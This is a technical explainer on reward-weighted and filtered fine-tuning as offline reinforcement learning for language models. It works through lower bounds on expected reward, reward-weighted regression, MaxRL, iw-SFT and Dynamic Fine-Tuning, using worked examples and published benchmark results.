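All three models learned from the same frequencies and rewards, and all three ask equally often afterwards. A developer therefore can't determine which row applies from those frequencies and rewards alone. The developer also has to know the task, in particular whether the right answer is available to the model before it asks.

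### The policy that maximises J

Dividing each conversation's weight, π₀(τ | x) · r(x, τ), by the average reward V(π₀) turns the weights into a probability distribution, here called the reward-weighted distribution. For a single context, J can then be written as

J(π) = −V(π₀) · KL(reward-weighted distribution ‖ π) + a constant

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the gradient for single decisions, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the same result in terms of cross-entropy, the usual fine-tuning loss. Weighted fine-tuning therefore imitates a reweighted log.

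In the example, the reward-weighted distribution consists of the two successful conversations, each with probability 0.5. A model that can change every step can match this distribution exactly, so the divergence falls to zero. If only the decision to ask can change, matching it would require control over the user's replies and intentions, so the smallest divergence the model can reach is log 4 ≈ 1.39. Multiplying this by V(π₀) = 0.2 gives 0.28, the difference between the lower bounds of 0.52 and 0.245.

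The model sets the probabilities of its own messages only, so the maximum has to be found one step at a time. Let h be everything that comes before some message, and let Q(h, a) be the average reward of the logged conversations in which the model sent message a at that point. The terms of J that involve this choice add up to

P₀(h) · Σₐ π₀(a | h) · Q(h, a) · log π(a | h)

where P₀(h) is the probability that a logged conversation reaches h. If the model can set its probabilities at each point independently, each sum is greatest when they are proportional to the weights π₀(a | h) · Q(h, a). These weights add up to V₀(h), the average reward of logged conversations that reach h, so the result is

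π(a | h) = π₀(a | h) · Q(h, a) / V₀(h)

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves this formula for sequences of decisions with positive rewards. If rewards may be zero, as here, a point with V₀(h) = 0 has no weight, so J does not depend on what the model does there.

The formula gives 0.2 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.5 for the decision to ask. For a correct answer after a question, it gives 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1 if the model controls whether the answer is correct. These are the probabilities found above.

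The formula also shows how much one step can improve. If the rest of the conversation goes on as before, the average reward from that point becomes

V₀(h) + Var(Q) / V₀(h)

where Var(Q) is the variance of Q(h, a) over the logging policy's choices. In the example, the averages are 0.5 for asking and 0.125 for guessing, with a variance of 0.0225, so the new value is 0.2 + 0.0225/0.2 = 0.3125. Štrupl and colleagues use the variance to prove that the step always improves the policy unless all the messages the policy might send have the same average reward. In that case there is nothing to learn from the rewards at that step.

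A language model cannot really set the probabilities at each point independently, because the same parameters produce all its messages. Štrupl and colleagues observe that if the model has to compromise, J gives more weight to errors at points that the logging policy reaches often and that lead to high rewards. In the example, the weight is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 after a question and 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 without one, so the two branches count equally even though the log has four times as many conversations without a question.

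### When looseness changes what the model learns

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the lower bound becomes looser throughout training as the model moves away from the policy that produced the data, which weakens the connection to reinforcement learning. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* makes the same criticism. The criticism is correct about the value of the bound, and it matters to anyone using J + C₁ to estimate how good a model is. But a loose bound does not imply that the model has learned the wrong thing, since the policy in the example was perfect despite a gap of 0.48.

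The stepwise formula gives a more useful test. It keeps every message that earned any reward in the log, however small the average. So with enough data and a model free to change every step it controls, maximising J gives the best policy only if all the kept messages are equally good once training has also improved the later turns, and the log includes some way of achieving the best result. The example passes when the model can learn the right answer by either route. It fails when guessing remains worse than asking, because half of the conversations still begin with a guess.

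More training on the same log does not remove this shortfall. Wang and colleagues prove that, for single decisions in which every action has a positive average reward, training on one log can reduce the distance from the best policy only to a fixed fraction of its starting value, however many updates are made. When only the decision to ask can change, the distance falls from 0.30 to 0.19 and stops there unless the developer collects a new log with the trained policy. For the same single-decision setting, they also prove that J and V rise by amounts of the same order during training on one log if the updates are small enough.

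Graded rewards can cause the same failure even when the model is able to learn everything. Suppose that in the first version of the example, where all mistakes are the model's own, a judge gives a wrong but well-explained answer 0.6 instead of 0. The wrong answers now have a total weight of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the correct ones 0.2, so the policy that maximises J is correct only 29% of the time, up from 20%. The lower bound is 0.697, only about 0.02 below this policy's average reward of 0.718, but a policy that is always correct would earn 1.

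The rewards in the Refit experiments were graded in this way. Mukherjee and colleagues used the overall score from a GPT-4o judge, which also reflected reasoning, comprehensiveness, teaching value and confidence. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the untrained model was correct 28% of the time when it reasoned before replying, and its average score before rescaling was 5.87. After Refit it was correct 71% of the time, but its average score was 5.59. Wrong answers must therefore have earned substantial rewards and so carried weight in training. Accuracy rose much more than such similar weights for right and wrong answers would suggest. Fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring conversations also raised accuracy, to 60%, so most of the increase did not depend on using the exact reward as the weight.

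## Reward-weighted regression: the older bound on the logarithm of expected reward

In the two-turn example, one policy is always right and so has a value of 1, but the linear bound V(π₀) + J(π) − J(π₀) guarantees only 0.52. An older bound, on the logarithm of V, gives exactly 1 from the same logged data. It comes from reward-weighted regression, a robot control method that trains with the same surrogate J.

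### Reward as a probability

Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a procedure that Hinton proposed in 1989 for problems without a sequence of decisions. They showed that, under some conditions, the procedure is guaranteed to increase the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. A gradient doesn't guarantee this, because it describes only the effect of small changes. Their proof treats the procedure as a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a method that Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977 for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden.

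To see what is hidden here, suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that after each conversation someone tosses a biased coin that lands on "success" with probability r. The overall probability of success is then the expected reward V. If the only thing known about a conversation is that it succeeded, the hidden part is which conversation it was. For the logging policy, Bayes' rule gives the answer:

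q(τ) = π₀(τ | x) · r(x, τ) / V(π₀)

This is the reward-weighted distribution from the two-turn example, called q from here on. If there are several contexts, q is a distribution over pairs of a context and a conversation, and V(π₀) is the average over all contexts.

EM alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes q for the current policy. The maximisation step then fits the policy to the reweighted conversations by maximising E_q[log π(τ | x)]. Because E_q[log π(τ | x)] = J(π)/V(π₀), the maximisation step is reward-weighted fine-tuning. Refit carries out each step once.

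The method does not require an actual coin toss, and the rewards need not be real probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) requires only that the reward be positive, so that it resembles an "(improper) probability distribution", meaning one that does not add up to 1. Dividing by V(π₀) corrects for the scale of the rewards. The expectation step is also easy in practice. A sample from the current policy already contains each action about as often as the policy chooses it, so the weight of each example is its reward divided by the sum of all the rewards.

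Peters and Schaal used the method to teach simulated robot arms which motor commands would move the hand along a desired path, with an immediate reward for each command. Their policy was a normal distribution whose mean was a linear function of features of the arm's state, so the maximisation step was a weighted least-squares regression with an exact solution, which explains the method's name. For an arm with three joints, the policy learned to give almost the same commands as the analytical optimum after about two hours of simulated practice. An arm with seven joints followed the path almost as accurately after about six hours, but its policy's commands were not as close to the optimum. For a language model, the maximisation step has no exact solution, so training uses gradient updates instead.

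### The bound from Jensen's inequality

Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm, states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Importance sampling gives V(π) = E_π₀[ r · u ], or V(π₀) · E_q[u], as long as π₀ can produce every rewarded conversation that π can. If it cannot, V(π) is larger than this. Taking logarithms and applying the inequality gives

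log V(π) ≥ log V(π₀) + log E_q[u] ≥ log V(π₀) + E_q[log u]

or, without the logarithms,

V(π) ≥ V(π₀) · exp(E_q[log u])

The factor exp(E_q[log u]) is the geometric mean of the likelihood ratios over the reward-weighted logged data. The true value uses the arithmetic mean, which is never smaller.

In the same notation, J(π) − J(π₀) = V(π₀) · E_q[log u], so the linear bound is V(π₀) · (1 + E_q[log u]). Since eᵐ ≥ 1 + m for any number m, the logarithmic bound is never below the linear one, and they are equal only when E_q[log u] = 0. Both increase with E_q[log u], so the same policy maximises both on the same pooled data, for any kind of model.

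The next table gives both bounds for six policies and the log of the two-turn example, where V(π₀) = 0.2. In the last three rows, training can change only how often the model asks.

| Policy | True V | Logarithmic bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks 50% of the time, always right | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Right 60% of the time, equally often by either route | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Asks 90% of the time, always right | 1 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
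| Asks 50% of the time | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| Asks 80% of the time | 0.425 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Asks 99% of the time | 0.496 | 0.05 | −0.078 |

The logarithmic bound is exact in the first two rows because both kinds of successful conversation became more likely by the same factor, 5 in the first row and 3 in the second. In general, it is exact when u is constant over the rewarded conversations and π has no rewarded conversations that π₀ lacks. Liang and Vlassis derive an equation from which the gap follows:

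log V(π) − (log V(π₀) + E_q[log u]) = KL(q ‖ q_π)

where q_π is the reward-weighted distribution of the new policy. The gap therefore depends only on how the mix of successful conversations has changed. A policy that succeeds five times as often with the same mix has no gap, whereas under the linear bound the higher success rate is itself a source of looseness.

The logarithmic bound also strengthens the improvement guarantee. When the policy in the first row replaces the logging policy, J rises by 0.32. The linear bound then implies that V rises by at least 0.32, and the logarithmic bound implies that V becomes at least five times as large.

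The older bound underestimates a policy's value by much less than the linear bound does, but maximizing either one on the same data gives the same policy. If only the decision to ask can change, both bounds are highest when the model asks 50% of the time, although always asking would be better.

The logarithmic bound is also more sensitive than the linear bound to having few logged conversations. In the example of the request whose only logged conversation had a one in a thousand chance of occurring and earned 0.5, the sample version of the linear bound is 3.95 for a model that has memorised the conversation. That is already impossible if no reward exceeds 1, but the sample version of the logarithmic bound is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. The logarithmic bound can also be far below the true value for long conversations. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, where the linear bound is −4 and the true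 value is 1, the logarithmic bound is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, which is at least a possible value for V.

### The linear bound before language models

The linear bound came later and was derived differently. Le Roux's version appeared in 2016, and in 2019 Ma and colleagues derived the bound from clipping, a common remedy for unstable importance sampling. Clipping replaces every likelihood ratio above some limit, say 10, with the limit itself. If rewards are not negative, the clipped average is a lower bound on V. Ma and colleagues observed that any function that never exceeds the ratio u also gives a lower bound, and they chose 1 + log u.

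Ma and colleagues propose a closer bound that can be used if the log includes the logging policy's probabilities. It uses u when u is below 1 and 1 + log u when u is above 1. This matters when the model has to do less of something that sometimes worked. In the two-turn example where only the decision to ask can change, the ordinary surrogate's penalty for giving up successful guesses keeps the model asking only 50% of the time. Losing those guesses reduces the closer bound by no more than they had contributed. The best policy under this bound asks 80% of the time and has a value of 0.425, compared with 0.3125 under the ordinary surrogate.

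Liang and Vlassis applied the linear bound, which they credit to Ma and colleagues, to recommender systems and tested it on two public data sets of clicks and purchases in online shops. On the first, YooChoose, a policy that maximised the bound placed the item the customer later bought among its top five suggestions 32.2% of the time. The figure was 31.7% for a policy that only imitated the log and 24.5% for one trained with importance sampling. On the second, RetailRocket, it was 63.1% for both the bound and imitation, and 25.7% for importance sampling. Liang and Vlassis also measured each policy's distance from the logging policy on a scale from 0 to 0.69. On YooChoose, the distance was 0.09 for the policy that maximised the bound and 0.53 for the one trained with importance sampling.

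These results fit the theory, in which the surrogate keeps the policy close to the logged data and produces safe but small improvements. The evidence is indirect because the scores measure agreement with what customers did under the old system, not the reward the new policy would earn if customers used it. Liang and Vlassis's own method, which weights examples by an exponential of their estimated advantage, scored higher on both data sets, at 37.2% and 66.5%.

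### Repeated rounds

After each maximisation step, the new policy generates new data and EM repeats both steps. In the two-turn example where only the decision to ask can change, asking succeeds 1/2 of the time and guessing succeeds 1/8 of the time, so each round multiplies the odds of asking by 0.5/0.125 = 4.

| Logs used | Probability of asking | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.3125 |
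| 2 | 0.80 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.478 |

The best possible value is 0.5. After a fourth log the model asks 98% of the time, and each later round cuts the remaining shortfall to about a quarter of its size. Several rounds can therefore reach the policy that one round on one log could not, but each round needs a new set of conversations.

Štrupl and colleagues proved that such rounds lead to the best policy in general, and not only to a policy that further rounds cannot improve. They assume that

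- every reward is positive
- the first policy gives every action some probability in every situation
- the policy can take any form, with no limits from a model's parameters
- each round uses exact average rewards, as if from unlimited data, for the latest policy.

Under these conditions, plus some technical ones when actions are continuous, the value converges to the maximum. With finitely many situations and actions, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence, as in the example. Štrupl and colleagues also give a case that converges no faster than this, and one with continuous actions that converges more slowly. To illustrate the theorem, they ran the update on a small grid of four rooms where an agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. The error, averaged over 100 random starting policies, fell smoothly towards zero.

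A language model does not meet the last two conditions. Its parameters link all its messages, and Štrupl and colleagues expect such models to converge at best to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A finite log may also contain no examples of a good but rare kind of conversation, or only examples that happened to earn no reward. A model that fitted that log perfectly would never produce such a conversation again, so it could not reappear in later logs.

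Adding a positive constant to every reward slows training. If every reward in the example were higher by 1, each round would multiply the odds of asking by only 1.5/1.125 ≈ 1.33, and the model would need 15 rounds instead of three to reach 94%. A judge who gave 0.5 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one would slow training by the same amount, because the ratio between the average rewards would be the same. Štrupl and colleagues note that Dayan and Hinton had already observed this slowdown.

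Adding a constant to the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but other transformations may change it. Peters and Schaal passed their rewards through a nonlinear function and adjusted it during training, which made learning about four times as fast in a simple test. They required the function to be strictly monotonic, among other conditions, so that the optimal solution would stay the same. Štrupl and colleagues show with a counterexample that such conditions are not enough. One action always earns 1, and the other earns 2 a third of the time and otherwise nothing. The first action is better because the second averages only 0.67. Replacing each reward r by 3ʳ changes the averages to 3 and 3.67, so the second action now looks better. In a conversation, the user's replies can also make the outcome uncertain, so the exponential weights of a method like DRIFT may favour a risky choice over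 a reliable one that earns more on average.

### Dividing rewards by each prompt's average

So far, each conversation in the log has been weighted by its reward, regardless of its prompt. A prompt with low average reward therefore has little influence on training. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, that the log has equally many conversations for two prompts, and that the model succeeds 50% of the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on the other. The successful conversations for the easier prompt then have 50 times the total weight of those for the harder one.

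A developer can remove this difference by dividing each reward by the average reward for its prompt. A success on the easy prompt then has a weight of 2 and one on the hard prompt a weight of 100, so both prompts have the same total weight. This changes the objective. Let V(π, x) be the expected reward on prompt x and qₓ the reward-weighted distribution for that prompt alone. Applying the logarithmic bound to each prompt and then averaging gives

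E_x[ log V(π, x) ] ≥ E_x[ log V(π₀, x) ] + E_x E_qₓ[ log u ]

The last term is the normalised surrogate plus a constant. Training now raises a lower bound on the average of the logarithms of the expected rewards, instead of on the logarithm of their average.

The two objectives have the same best policy for a single prompt, but they can rank policies differently across several prompts. Raising success on a hard prompt from 1% to 2% increases the average logarithm as much as raising success on an easy prompt from 50% to 100%, although the second change adds 50 times as much to V. If success on the hard prompt rose from 1% to 2% while success on the easy one fell from 50% to 40%, the average logarithm would rise, but V would fall from 0.255 to 0.21. Improving the normalised surrogate therefore doesn't guarantee that V improves.

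One way to choose between them is by what the developer needs. V is the share of prompts on which a single attempt succeeds. The sum of the logarithms is the log-probability that a single attempt at each prompt succeeds on every prompt, so one prompt with a very low chance of success can make the sum very low.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that a common way of training on correct answers implicitly optimizes this logarithm. The developer samples answers from the current model, keeps the correct ones and averages their gradients separately for each prompt. This average is close to the gradient of the logarithm of the success probability, and the match becomes exact if the developer keeps sampling until a fixed number of answers are correct. For the hard prompt, that takes about 100 attempts per correct answer.

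Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens with a fixed number of attempts. For a success probability p,

log p = −Σₖ (1 − p)ᵏ / k, with k = 1, 2, 3, …

and (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. The gradient of log p is therefore a sum over k, with weights 1/k, of the gradients of the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Dividing by the number of successes among N attempts, and skipping prompts that have none, keeps the first N terms on average. The gradient of p then has the multiplier (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p.

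| Objective | Multiplier at p = 0.5 | Multiplier at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation | 2 | 10 |
| Log success, 3 attempts | 1.75 | 2.97 |
| Log success, 16 attempts | 2.00 | 14.9 |
| Log success, unlimited attempts | 2 | 100 |

With three conversations per task, as in the Refit experiments, normalising by the successes in the log would hardly favour the hard prompt. In 97% of cases, all three of its conversations would fail and so contribute nothing to training.

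Tajwar and colleagues call their method MaxRL and regard the logarithm of the success probability as the principled objective. Their analogy is with supervised learning, which maximises the log-probability of the right answer. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the success probability itself, and note that the analogy is exact only if each prompt has a single correct output. A flexible enough model would maximise both objectives by always answering correctly, so the choice matters only for the course of training and for models that can't answer every prompt correctly.

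The experiments so far favour the logarithm when successes are rare. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a small model to solve mazes, MaxRL with four attempts per maze did better than a form of REINFORCE with 128. They also trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and tested each on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all of them. Given many attempts per test problem, MaxRL solved more problems than the untrained model in seven of the eight comparisons, whereas GRPO often solved fewer. *ANCORA* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns partly by posing its own problems. It uses the same objective as MaxRL, so a single success among eight attempts counts eight times as much as in REINFORCE.

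The derivation of MaxRL assumes rewards of 0 and 1 and new attempts sampled from the current model at every update. Tajwar and colleagues leave graded rewards, multi-turn tasks and training on another policy's data to future work. The lower bound on the logarithm of expected reward covers those cases, but maximizing the bound may not maximize the logarithm itself.

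## Filtered fine-tuning and iw-SFT: success-or-failure rewards and a closer bound

If every reward is 0 or 1, reward-weighted fine-tuning needs no weights. Failed conversations drop out, successful ones all count equally, and what remains is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the successes. This is filtered fine-tuning. With E₊ for the average over the successful logged conversations, the surrogate is

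J(π) = V(π₀) · E₊[ log π(τ | x) ]

and the lower bound becomes

V(π) ≥ V(π₀) · (1 + E₊[ log u ])

The factor V(π₀), the logging policy's success rate, does not depend on π, so training can ignore it. Qin and Springenberg conclude that fine-tuning on curated examples is already a kind of reinforcement learning, in which the reward is the curator's decision to keep an example. V is then the probability that the model produces something the curator would have kept, so the bound is only as useful as the rule for keeping examples.

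Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, tested filtered fine-tuning on single-turn mathematics problems. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, write four answers to each of 100,000 problems, and fine-tuned it on the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 24.0%. The online methods PPO and GRPO reached 28.7% and 32.0%.

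### Keeping the best conversations

Conversations seldom simply succeed or fail, so filtering them requires turning a graded score into a decision about which to keep. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) does this to teach a model to ask clarifying questions. A second model plays a user whose preferences are hidden from the first, and the two hold several conversations about the same task. A third model, which can see the preferences, writes a good answer to the task. A conversation's score is the log-probability that the first model assigns to this answer after the conversation, so a question scores well if the user's reply makes the answer more probable. The method fine-tunes the first model on the highest-scoring conversations, then repeats the procedure with the improved model. After two rounds, its answers were preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

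These scores are logarithms of probabilities and therefore negative, so using them directly as weights in Refit would lose the lower bound. Selecting the best conversation avoids this problem because the weights are then 0 and 1, but it changes the objective. If the developer keeps the best of k conversations, the average weight of a conversation is proportional to its chance of beating k − 1 others from the logging policy. Training then raises a lower bound on the probability that a conversation from the new policy would beat k − 1 from the logging policy, not on the average score.

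This matters if luck affects the score. In the ambiguous financial table example, the logging policy asks which year the user meant 10% of the time. Asking earns 0.9, a lucky guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. Suppose a developer keeps the best of three conversations and skips any group where all three earned 0. A conversation with a question is then kept only if no guess in its group was lucky, so a model that fits the selected conversations asks 8% of the time, less than before. With the best of ten, it asks 0.2% of the time. STaR-GATE's score avoids this problem because it depends on the probability of the right answer rather than the outcome of a single guess. That probability is 0.5 before asking and close to 1 afterwards. Any conversation with a question therefore beats any without one, and keeping the best of three would raise the frequency of asking to 27%.

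A fixed threshold treats all conversations above it as equally good and ignores how bad the others were. In the financial table example, a threshold of 0.5 keeps both questions and lucky guesses, and the trained model asks 18% of the time, compared with 17% when conversations are weighted by their rewards. A threshold of 0.95 keeps only the lucky guesses, so the model stops asking and its expected reward falls from 0.54 to 0.50. The lower bound is still correct, but it applies to the share of conversations that score above 0.95, which rises from 45% to 50%.

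Discarding information can also help. In the earlier example of a judge who gives 0.6 to a wrong but well-explained answer, weighting by reward produces a model that is correct only 29% of the time. Training only on conversations that earned a reward of 1 would make the model always correct, if training can remove all the mistakes.

Qin and Springenberg suggest a compromise called SFT(Q), which uses several thresholds instead of one. An example counts once for each threshold it passes. They tested this on simulated robots that learn to run and hop from recorded movements. Plain filtering kept the best 10% of the recordings, while SFT(Q) counted the best 5% twice and the best 2% three times. On recordings of mixed quality, the three robots' scores rose from 35.1 to 39.3, from 79.0 to 84.9 and from 58.8 to 66.2, though the standard deviations over five training runs were between 3 and 7. On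 recordings from expert policies, where the best examples differ little from the rest, the extra thresholds made no clear difference.

### One correct response

Ordinary fine-tuning data has one example response y* for each prompt and no recorded failures. It fits the same framework if the reward is 1 for producing y* exactly and 0 for anything else. The expected reward on the prompt is then the probability of the example,

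V(π, x) = π(y* | x)

and fine-tuning maximises log π(y* | x). If the logging policy is an expert who always writes y*, then u = V and the lower bound is the inequality V ≥ 1 + log V.

Like MaxRL, fine-tuning therefore aims to maximize the logarithm of the expected reward, averaged over prompts. This objective ranks policies in the same order as V when there is a single prompt, but the rankings can differ when there are several.

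A reward for exact matches is a strange goal because it gives nothing for a correct answer in different words. *GFT* (2026) calls fine-tuning a degenerate case of reinforcement learning for this reason. Such a reward makes even less sense in a conversation, because the model cannot reproduce a whole example unless the user sends the same replies. A reward for a correct final answer accepts many conversations, but making one successful conversation more likely can make others less likely. This tradeoff causes filtered fine-tuning to stop at the wrong policy in the two-turn example.

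### Moving the point where the bound is exact

Qin and Springenberg propose importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, or iw-SFT, to keep the bound close to V as the policy moves away from π₀. The idea is to insert a third policy q, which the developer can choose, into the likelihood ratio:

V(π) = E_π₀[ (q/π₀) · (π/q) · r ]

Here each policy stands for the probability it gives to the trajectory. Applying the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u to the ratio π/q only, and leaving q/π₀ as it is, gives

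V(π) ≥ E_π₀[ (q/π₀) · r · (1 + log(π/q)) ]

If q is fixed, the only part that changes during training is

E_π₀[ (q/π₀) · r · log π ]

This is the old surrogate with each trajectory also weighted by q/π₀. When q = π₀, the weight is 1 and the method reduces to filtered fine-tuning. For any other q, the bound is exact at π = q, as long as π₀ can produce every rewarded trajectory that q can.

The two-turn example shows the effect when training can change only how often the model asks. The logging policy asks 20% of the time, and the last column gives the bound for a q that asks 50% of the time.

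| Probability of asking | V | Bound exact at π₀ | Bound exact at q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.113 |
| 50% | 0.3125 | 0.245 | 0.3125 |
| 80% | 0.425 | 0.200 | 0.373 |
| 99% | 0.496 | −0.078 | 0.239 |

The new bound is closer to V for policies that ask often, and further from it near the logging policy. It is highest for the policy that asks 80% of the time, whereas the old bound was highest at 50%. If the developer then sets q to that policy, the next bound is highest at 94%. Repeated rounds of reward-weighted regression reached the same policies but used a new log each time, while here a single log is enough if it is large. Le Roux's method constructs new bounds from old trajectories in the same way, and Qin and Springenberg build on it.

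They illustrate this with an even simpler choice between two levers. The left lever pays out half of the time and the right one always does, and the recorded policy π₀ pulls each equally often. Filtered fine-tuning on the payouts learns to pull the right lever two times in three, for an average reward of 5/6. With weights that follow the current policy, the model learns to pull the right lever every time. The extra information comes from π₀, although they say that iw-SFT can "recover" it from the discarded failures. If π₀ tries both levers equally often and one has twice as many successes, that lever must succeed twice as often, which can be worked out without the failures.

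### Choosing q and limiting the weights

The bound would be closest if q equaled the current policy at every update. The weight q/π₀ would then be the likelihood ratio u, and the gradient would be E_π₀[ u · r · ∇log π ], which is the gradient of V estimated by importance sampling. So iw-SFT lies between filtered fine-tuning, with q = π₀, and an importance-weighted policy gradient, with q = π. The further q moves from π₀, the closer the bound can be to V at the current policy, but the more the estimate depends on a few conversations with very large weights.

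Qin and Springenberg therefore use an older copy of the policy as q. They either replace the copy with the current policy at regular intervals or move it slightly towards the current policy at each update. They also limit the weights by clipping each token's ratio or by multiplying the log-ratios by a small number before summing them.

The lower bound still holds when the weights are clipped. The proof works for any positive weight w on each trajectory, because it does not require the probabilities under q to add up to 1. The bound is then exact for a policy with π = w · π₀ on every rewarded trajectory, if such a policy exists. But clipping may change which policy training reaches, as Qin and Springenberg acknowledge.

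A larger difficulty is that the weights require π₀. Someone who fine-tunes on text from another company's model usually cannot obtain the probabilities that model assigned to the text. Qin and Springenberg used their own starting model, π̂₀, as a substitute. With weights of q/π̂₀, the lower bound remains valid but is no longer exact at q. Even if q equals the current policy, the ratio inside the logarithm is π̂₀/π₀, which compares the starting model with the real source of the data. For a text of several thousand tokens, this ratio can be extremely far from 1, and updating q does not change it. The argument that iw-SFT keeps the bound close therefore does not apply to their language model experiment.

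### The 2025 experiments

For this experiment, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on S1.1K, a set of 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. They report that a Gemini Flash model wrote the reasoning and that the set's creators selected the examples for quality and diversity from about 59,000 candidates. The main baseline was s1.1, which other researchers had trained from the same model by plain fine-tuning on the same data.

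| Test | Untrained model | s1.1 | iw-SFT | iw-SFT with weights per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| MATH500 | 84.0 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 60.6 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. The iw-SFT score of 66.7% on AIME 2024, reported in 2025, was the best at the time for an open model trained on open data, though Gemini 2.5 scored 92.0%. Of the 30 problems, iw-SFT solved 20 and plain fine-tuning solved 17. Plain fine-tuning did better on the first paper of AIME 2025, which has 15 problems. In the notes published with the model, Qin and Springenberg give eight correct answers (53.3%) for iw-SFT and nine (60.0%) for s1.1.

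The exact weights in this experiment are also unclear. The paper gives limits of 0.2 and 1.8, which make sense for a ratio, where 1 means no change. But its formula applies them to the logarithm of the ratio, where 0 means no change, and then multiplies the result by 0.1. If the formula is taken literally, each token would add at least 0.02 to the logarithm of the weight. A 1,000-token example would then start with a weight of about 485 million instead of 1, and longer examples would start with far larger weights.

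The robot experiments fit the theory better, because Qin and Springenberg first trained a policy to imitate all the recordings and used it as π₀. On mixed recordings, adding importance weights to SFT(Q) raised the score from 66.2 to 75.8 for the walking robot, but only from 39.3 to 40.9 and from 84.9 to 85.0 for the other two robots. On expert recordings, the differences were well within the variation between runs. In a simulated kitchen with few successful examples, the score rose from 58.2 to 61.8 over three runs, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 4.1. With this reasonable estimate of π₀, the weights produced one clear gain and several small or doubtful ones.

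### Dynamic Fine-Tuning: the same gradient with another weight

Wu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, arrived at a different weight by rewriting the fine-tuning gradient. With one correct response,

∇log π(y* | x) = ∇π(y* | x) / π(y* | x)

The numerator is the gradient of the expected reward for an exact match, so on a single prompt fine-tuning moves in the same direction as reinforcement learning, but its step is larger by a factor of 1/π(y* | x). Written as an average over the model's own outputs, the fine-tuning gradient is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the example and an extra weight of 1/π. Wu and colleagues call this an ill-posed implicit reward because the weight becomes very large when the example is unlikely, and they blame it for fine-tuned models' tendency to generalise poorly.

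Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by π(y* | x) and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. The factor cancels the 1/π(y* | x) that comes from differentiating the log, which leaves ∇π(y* | x), exactly the online gradient for this reward.

Fine-tuning, however, never samples from the model's own outputs, so it does not suffer the variance that weights of 1/π would cause in such samples. Its gradient is also bounded for unlikely tokens. A language model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, log p rises with the token's score at a rate of 1 − p, which is never more than 1, while p itself rises at a rate of p(1 − p). For p = 0.01, the rates are 0.99 and 0.0099. DFT actually makes unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing to training.

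Treating fine-tuning as reinforcement learning does not by itself determine which examples should count for more, and it has also led to a correction opposite to DFT's. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 and nothing subtracted from it, and objects that examples the model has mastered get the same weight as examples it cannot solve. It subtracts the model's current probability of success, p, which leaves a weight of 1 − p. An example with a success probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.99, where DFT would give it 0.01.

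Wu and colleagues also compared versions of DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained with 100,000 worked solutions. The version that follows from the derivation weights each response by its whole probability. Its average accuracy was 15.8%, no better than the untrained model's 15.9%, which they attribute to these probabilities being so small that hardly any training signal remains. The version they recommend weights each token by its own probability, and it reached 31.6%. It maximises the sum of the tokens' probabilities, each given the correct text so far, which is the expected number of tokens the model would match. It therefore departs from the online objective, which is the probability of getting the whole response right.

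### What later comparisons measured for iw-SFT

Wu and colleagues trained five models on the same 100,000 solutions and give average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Plain fine-tuning | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
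| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 39.6 | 37.2 |

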